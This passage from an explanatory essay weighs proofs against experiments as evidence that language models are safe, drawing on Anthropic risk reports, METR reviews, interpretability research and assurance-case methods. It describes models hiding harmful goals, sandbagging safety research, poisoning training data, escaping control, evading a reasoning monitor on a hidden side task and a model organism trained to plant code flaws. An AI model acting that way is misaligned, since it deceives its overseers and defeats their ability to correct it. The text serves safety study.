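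METR also pointed out that Anthropic never specifies how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. This matters for interpretability too, because without a standard set in advance, researchers who find a worrying feature can always decide that it is not worrying enough to count.

METR's confidence was based partly on evidence from outside the report. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and the reviewers wrote that they would have been less sure of their conclusion without that evidence.

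### A larger role for steering in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the company released only to selected customers. Anthropic rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure, but also probably its riskiest, because people give more capable models harder tasks and more freedom.

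A model with a harmful goal might behave well for many months to avoid being caught. Behavioural tests would then reveal nothing, so this is where evidence from inside the model would be most valuable. Anthropic's main reply is that no model up to the level of Opus 4.6 is likely to have become so careful without first making some detectable mistakes. The company adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" on recent models. White-box investigation examines a model's internals. The *Sabotage Risk Report* has nearly the same sentence about recent models such as Opus 4.5. In both cases, the white-box work only strengthens a conclusion Anthropic had reached on other grounds.

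The assessment of Mythos Preview found no sign of a consistent harmful goal. Anthropic considers three explanations: the model has no such goal, the model hid it, or the tests never triggered it. The company thinks hiding is unlikely because Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task while a monitor read its reasoning. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. To address the possibility that the tests never triggered a harmful goal, Anthropic relies largely on records of the model's behavior in real work at the company. It concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown harmful tendencies.

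Steering matters more here than the open-ended interpretability work. When researchers suppressed representations related to evaluation awareness, Mythos Preview cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the model is not hiding a dangerous tendency when it recognises a test, although the company relies more on records of real use. It also admits that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose such a tendency. Researchers did not use steering in the most realistic tests, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers.

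Every exercise with model organisms before April had ended in detection, but in the latest one, Anthropic's audit failed. Researchers had trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked with the same external memory file across several sessions. The failure fits the calculation above, since the auditors never created those conditions and so did not reach the part of the input space where the harmful behaviour occurred. Separate monitoring of the model's actions did catch the behaviour.

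One condition from Grosse's sketch appears to hold, since Anthropic reports that it does not train its models against monitors that read activations. The two exceptions it lists to its wider monitoring policy both involved the text of the model's reasoning. One was a technical error that, in about 8% of training episodes, exposed this reasoning to the code that assigns rewards. Mythos Preview may therefore have had some practice at controlling what it writes, but not at evading tests of its activations.

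### How much depends on the model's intentions

Both reports list ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. For each, Anthropic rates how much reassurance it takes from the model probably having no tendency to attempt it, and how much from monitoring. Interpretability can contribute to the first rating, along with evidence from training and behaviour.

| Possible sabotage | Lack of tendency, Opus 4.6 | Monitoring, Opus 4.6 | Lack of tendency, Mythos Preview | Monitoring, Mythos Preview |
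|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across much safety research | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Targeted tampering with safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden vulnerabilities in code that help later models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Escaping the company's control and operating independently | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
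| Running inside the company without permission | Moderate | Weak | Weak for doing it, moderate for using it to cause harm | Weak |

Deliberately poor work shows most clearly why evidence about a model's intentions matters. If a model writes slightly worse code whenever the code is for safety research, a monitor may find nothing to flag, because each failure looks like an honest mistake. Anthropic was strongly reassured by Opus 4.6's apparent lack of any such tendency but only moderately reassured about Mythos Preview, and the monitoring was weak for both models. Anthropic partly compensates by having people check the model's research, which works only as long as they don't trust the model to work alone.

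### The August report and METR's second look

Anthropic changed the rating again in the August *Risk Report*, raising its estimate of the risk from harmful actions by its own models from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026).

Both February reports have a separate section on exploratory interpretability, but the misalignment part of the August report does not. The first claim in that part is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them act harmfully without detection. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that these capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than it believes.

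In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the argument for METR in October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

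The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes weaker as models become more capable. To replace it, a developer would need much better evidence about what its models are inclined to do. Interpretability is one of the few possible sources of such evidence that do not depend on observing the models' behavior.

### Tests from the outside, and the missing proofs

Google DeepMind has also made a case based on limited ability, arguing that a model lacks the skills needed to scheme, or secretly pursue goals that conflict with those of its developers. An external review in April 2026 criticised the case for relying on black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, and for including no interpretability evidence. The criticism matters because a capable schemer might fail such tests on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with its own tests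 of secret-keeping but considers deliberate failure unlikely.

The evidence about model internals in the alignment assessments of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is all empirical, with no theorems or proved bounds. Such bounds come from methods that work on networks many orders of magnitude smaller.

Besides the obstacle of size, a proof that a model has no harmful goal needs a mathematical definition of a harmful goal. In the April update, Anthropic suggests a rough measure of how consistently a model is misaligned: the share of inputs that lead to computations we would consider misaligned "if we had perfect interpretability". This is the quantity $c$ in the calculation above. But Anthropic adds in a footnote that even with perfect interpretability, it may be hard to decide which reasoning counts as misaligned. Until someone defines this precisely, there is no exact statement to prove.

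## How much a proof and how much an experiment should count

Some researchers think developers should have to write down such definitions and prove that their systems meet them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that the most capable AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues regard tests and interpretability as useful but too weak to provide this level of assurance.

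### The argument for proofs

The argument for giving proofs more weight has three premises that its supporters state and one that they often leave unstated:

1. A proof covers every case in its domain, including cases that nobody thought to test.
2. Other people can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it.
3. A proof does not depend on which examples the researchers chose.
4. The proved statement is close to the safety claim, and its domain includes the conditions in which people will use the system.

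If all four are true, a proof should outweigh any number of successful tests.

Full coverage matters most when someone is looking for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around its precautions within a day. An attacker can also plant a trigger in a model so that finding it is cryptographically hard for anyone who doesn't already know it.

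Jason Gross, lead author of the work on compact proofs, gives another example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Suppose somebody proves the seemingly trivial fact that a web browser never prints a page unless the user clicks "print". An attacker who could run any code on the computer could also make it print, so the proof rules out that whole class of attacks. Evidence that unrequested printing is very rare would not rule them out, because an attacker needs only one case.

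A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof of any length, so a regulator who wants to check a proof independently has to trust only that program. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which rival states could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing.

Supporters also argue for proof by analogy with other industries, but these arguments are less convincing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But engineers use that theory to calculate estimates with safety margins, not to prove that a bridge will stand. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The bounds for drugs come from experiments,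 in the form of clinical trials. Both analogies support demanding numbers from developers, whether or not those numbers come from proofs.

### Defining "safe"

Most objections concern the unstated premise. For example, a developer might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that verifying this requires a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs. The proof could then be no more reliable than the probes or similar tools used to extract them.

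A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend starting with narrow requirements, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to define.

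Gross is less worried about choosing the right property. He suggests proving a weak substitute, for example that a second model would judge the output harmless, and then studying the proof. If the proof is short enough, it should show the main reasons the outputs look harmless, and people could judge whether those reasons are good. This assumes that a short explanation of one property also applies to related properties, which Gross describes as a general pattern or hypothesis, not an established result. When Filan said this made him more pessimistic about ever getting such proofs, Gross agreed that pessimism was warranted.

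Gross proposes covering rare inputs by stating the theorem for all sequences of tokens up to some length, sampled uniformly. Nearly all such sequences are gibberish, so a model could behave well on 99.99% of them and badly on every sentence a person would write. An average over these sequences would therefore be almost worthless for safety, and only a proof that allowed no exceptions would help.

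### From the proof to the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. The engineers of the rover that landed on Mars in 2021 had used formal verification to guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

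Dickson expects the threats that worry people most to be the hardest to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. A complete model of how a new virus affects a person would have to cover trillions of more complicated cells for years. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection, comparing what such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson also asks how users would know that a proof describes the system they are using, since someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet cannot see which model is running.

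The objection about viruses is partly unfair. As a reader commented on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, proving that a machine refuses a given list of DNA sequences doesn't require simulating a human body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a system that would verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a bound, which would require a model of how sequences cause disease. In a separate reply, another supporter of provably safe AI accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, because much more powerful adversaries and more mathematically capable AI may both arrive within a decade.

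Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply, which is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world and a world model at least states them. They also show how to discount a guarantee when the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a system proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

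With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the chance of no errors is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The proof is equally correct in both cases, so they recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a trustworthy backup when events don't match the world model.

### Proofs about large models

Gross does not expect compact proofs about the models that companies deploy today, unless the proof amounts to running the model on nearly every input and skipping a few near-duplicates. He told Filan that essentially all of the work in existing proofs goes into handling the gap between the idealised explanation and the real network, where structureless noise builds up.

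One project that Gross advises tries to build proofs from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on all of a model's layers together. Part of the method requires about one run of the model for every pair of features, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would need about 270 million runs, and one with a million features would need about a trillion. This saves computation only if the alternative is to check more inputs than that, and Gross acknowledges that the method might not need less computation than brute force.

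Better AI mathematicians alone would not remove this obstacle. They can make proofs much easier to find, but a compact proof must also take little compute to check, and a model may have no short proof. They also would not settle what the theorem should state.

Gross sees more promise in proving things about something other than the original model. For high-stakes uses, he recommends having a general model write a small program and proving things about that program. Where a neural network is unavoidable, he would first simplify it, or have an AI rewrite it as code that follows the same principles. *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy version, in which an automated tool extracted the algorithm for addition from a trained network, wrote it in Python, and proved that it works for all numbers. This guarantee applies to the Python program, and would apply to the original network only if someone also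 proved that the two agree.

### The argument for experiments

The argument for relying on experiments has premises of its own:

1. Researchers can test the system that people will actually use, at its full size.
2. A test needs no formal definition of harm, because people can judge each result.
3. A single failure refutes a claim that a system is always safe, whatever theory supported it.
4. The tested cases resemble the cases that matter, and the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

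Nearly all evidence about deployed models is experimental because experiments work on larger models and are more flexible than proofs. Experiments can also refute a theorem's premises, while the theorem itself cannot establish that they hold in a particular model.

Even representative tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. The 95% limit for this car is three failures per million miles. Its failure rate could well be above one per million miles, because a car that fails exactly that often on average would still complete a million miles safely 37% of the time. The limit no longer applies if other drivers change their behaviour, for instance by driving more aggressively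 around cars that always give way.

A bridge or a drug plausibly behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness makes this doubtful for a language model, and running more tests does not remove the doubt.

Proofs and experiments can therefore both miss the cases that matter. A proof eliminates sampling error within its domain, but that domain may still differ from real use. If most of the doubt about a system comes from that difference, replacing a good test with a proof over the same cases gains very little.

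### Why an absence is hard to establish

Neel Nanda, who did much to popularise mechanistic interpretability, argued in 2025 that it will not provide a highly reliable way to detect deception in very advanced AI, though he had previously believed it might. The usual argument for interpretability is that researchers have to look inside a deceptive model because it can control its output much more easily than its internal computations. Nanda accepts that tests of behaviour have deep flaws but thinks people who make this argument overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. The tools miss features and introduce errors, and researchers have no correct answer to compare their explanations with. Models may also contain many rare, messy special cases, and a capable model might learn to make its computations hard to read.

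It is especially difficult to prove that a model lacks a mechanism. A researcher who finds a mechanism for deception can show it to others and test what happens when they disable it, but one who finds none has to argue that the search would have found it. Nanda asks whether this would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. The percentage alone is not enough, since a rarely active mechanism could account for very little of the model's computation. Developers might avoid this problem by running only the part they understand, if that part were good enough to use. However, an explanation that merely reproduces activations could also reproduce the hidden mechanism.

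Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer among several, useful if it catches some problems that the other layers miss. For example, a probe that needs little compute could check every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more. Researchers could also use interpretability to suppress evaluation awareness, or to investigate strange behaviour after it occurs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple and boring but effective. He is uncertain about the longer term, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries that nobody can now predict.

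Like Nanda, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods. They disagree mainly about how reliable the strongest method could become. Nanda thinks that no method now in prospect will be highly reliable against an AI far more capable than people, while Dalrymple and colleagues think that verified guarantees could be.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases for depending too much on what developers fail to find. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They recommend that a safety case cover a system's whole life, from the first design decisions to its retirement. Developers can follow this advice for training data, monitoring and access controls, but it is harder to follow for the network itself because no engineer decided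 what each weight should do.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real model or test. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being "bad", meaning that it has some dangerous hidden trait. A test catches 70% of bad models and falsely flags 5% of good ones. If the result is clean, the chance that the model is bad becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = 3.4\%.$$

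A flag would raise the same chance from 10% to 61%. It multiplies the odds by 14, while a clean result divides them by only about 3, so a flag is much stronger evidence of a bad model than a clean result is of a good one.

A second clean result lowers the chance to 1.1% if the two tests fail independently. But suppose that both tests look for directions in activation space, and that 20% of bad models store the trait in a form that neither test can see, perhaps by magnitude. Each test still catches 70% of bad models overall, so it must catch 87.5% of the visible ones. The chance that a bad model passes both tests is

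$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.125^2 = 21\%,$$

compared with 9% for independent tests. After two clean results, the chance that the model is bad is now 2.5%.

The same calculation applies to a proof. Suppose that a theorem would rule out the trait if its premises held. The proof succeeds for every good model, but also for 10% of bad models, because one of its premises is false and nobody notices.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is bad |
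|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One clean test | 3.4% |
| Two clean tests, independent | 1.1% |
| Two clean tests, shared blind spot | 2.5% |
| Three clean tests, independent | 0.3% |
| Three clean tests, shared blind spot | 2.5% |
| A proof whose premises fail for 10% of bad models | 1.1% |
| The same proof and one independent clean test | 0.3% |

With these numbers, the proof counts almost exactly as much as two independent tests that each miss 30% of bad models. Its logic is perfect, but doubt about its premises limits how much it can contribute. If the premises failed for only 0.1% of bad models, the chance would fall to about 0.01%, and matching the proof would take about six such tests.

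A third test with the same blind spot adds almost nothing. A developer would need six independent tests of this quality to stop 99.9% of bad models, but could not reach that rate with any number of tests that share a blind spot of 20%. After a first clean result, a mediocre test of a different kind can therefore be more useful than an excellent test of the same kind.

In practice, nobody knows these inputs. Developers can measure a detection rate on models they have deliberately made bad, but naturally bad models may differ. The size of a shared blind spot is even harder to measure, because neither test detects the cases in it. Researchers could plant traits in forms that linear tools are expected to miss and see how often each test fails.

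### How engineers handle doubts about premises

Safety engineers faced similar problems long before language models. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed one method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) because they thought existing safety cases worked poorly for systems based on machine learning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the method's side claims, which state what each argument assumes and are added to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. Each step should be deductive as far as possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are.

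The method also requires a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. A defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types:

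- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might not follow, even if the evidence is sound.

When engineers resolve a doubt, they add new claims and evidence, so the safety case grows as people challenge it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes workshops held to find these doubts, which it calls defeaters. Any doubts that remain are listed, and somebody must explicitly accept them before the case is complete.

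Engineers disagree about how to express the resulting confidence. They can report how many of the identified defeaters they have resolved, such as 8 out of 10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and the two that remain could be the only important ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reject any single measure and judge a case by the strength of the positive argument, the search for defeaters, and the doubts that remain.

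Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to attach probabilities to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to be right. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95.$$

This multiplication assumes that the components fail independently. Adding up the doubts doesn't require that assumption and gives nearly the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. A longer argument needs higher confidence in each component, since with thirty components at 99.3% each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 81%.

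Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such high confidence in judgements about uncertain future events. They still recommend that developers try to estimate their confidence, because the attempt improves the case, and that people outside the company search for defeaters. They add that several different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence. This depends on whether the arguments can fail for the same reason, as the calculation with shared blind spots shows.

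Confidence in an argument is separate from any probability stated in its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 95% of the time. A theorem might show that a model's failure rate is at most one in a million, but a developer who is only 90% sure of the premises can be only 90% sure of that limit.

### One theorem and one probe

Applying this method to interpretability gives results that the sources do not state, so the two examples that follow are inferences.

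Suppose a developer claims that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, and the evidence is that reviewers found no such feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. To justify inferring that a feature missing from the dictionary is also missing from the model, the developer cites the theorem by Chen and colleagues that, under certain conditions, training an autoencoder finds every feature.

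Related concepts probably occur together more often than the theorem allows. This is an undercutting defeater, because the claim wouldn't follow even if the theorem and the dictionary were both fine. The reviewers may also have mislabelled a feature for deception, which would weaken the evidence. A probe that detects deception from the same activations would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be evidence that the claim is false.

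Even if the developer were 90% sure of each of the theorem's four main conditions, and these doubts were independent, the chance that all four held would be only 66%. The theorem has further conditions about training, and nobody can check most of the conditions directly. Rechecking the proof would not resolve these doubts. The developer should therefore claim only that reviewers found no feature for deception in this dictionary, which is true but gives little assurance about the model.

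Suppose a developer uses a linear probe to detect deceptive answers. In a test with 200 known deceptive answers, the probe flags 190, a detection rate of 95% (95% confidence interval: 91–97%). The developer claims that the probe will catch at least 90% of deceptive answers in deployment.

This claim has defeaters too. If the researchers told the model to lie in the test, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction, which undermines the evidence. The rate may not hold in real conversations if they differ from the test. An outside team might also rebut the claim by finding enough deceptive answers that the probe does not flag.

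Here, however, the developer can investigate each doubt on the deployed model. Researchers can collect cases in which nobody told the model to lie, test the probe on samples from real use, and pay outsiders to look for misses. If the rate drops to 70%, they can report that. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording each defeater's scope and assumptions, the events that should trigger a new evaluation, and the risk that remains. For a probe, any further training of the model should trigger a new evaluation.

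In this comparison, the probe result should count for more than the theorem, even though the theorem has no sampling error, because the developer can check the premises that connect the probe to the safety claim. A proof should count for more than an experiment in the case of a small program that controls a dangerous machine, if engineers have proved that the program never sends a forbidden command and can confirm that the machine runs exactly that program.

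### Matching evidence to claims

How much a result should count depends on the claim it has to support. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. One way to reduce that risk is to decide in advance what each result can support and what would overturn it. The matching of results to claims below is an inference from the theorems and experiments, and no single source recommends it.

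| Evidence | Claim it can support | Premise to check on the deployed model | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved bound on average performance | This network is right on at least a stated share of a stated set of inputs | The weights and arithmetic are the same, and real inputs follow the assumed distribution | Real inputs cluster where the network fails |
| Certified agreement between a circuit and the network | The two give nearly the same output everywhere in a stated region | Real inputs fall inside the region | The two disagree on an ordinary input outside it |
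| Theorem about a class of models | Any model that meets the conditions has the property | Every condition holds, by measurement where possible | One condition fails by more than the theorem allows |
| Ablation or patching | Changing this part changes the behaviour on inputs like those tested | The effect recurs on new prompts, with activations close to natural ones | Unrelated parts have an equal effect, or another route preserves the behaviour |
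| High score for a proposed algorithm under swaps | The algorithm predicts how the network responds to these swaps | The same simple map works on new kinds of input | A rule that the network does not follow, or a random network, scores about as well |
| Linear probe | The information is present, and a monitor catches a stated share of cases like those tested | The detection rate is the same in real use | Another method finds many cases that the probe misses |
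| Sparse autoencoder feature | This direction predicts or changes a behaviour | The effect recurs on new text and is stronger than that of simple baselines | The feature also responds to something else that matters in use |
| Search of a model's internals that finds nothing | The model probably lacks traits that these tools detect well and that are often active | The search finds planted traits in similar models, stored in several different forms | The same search misses a planted trait |
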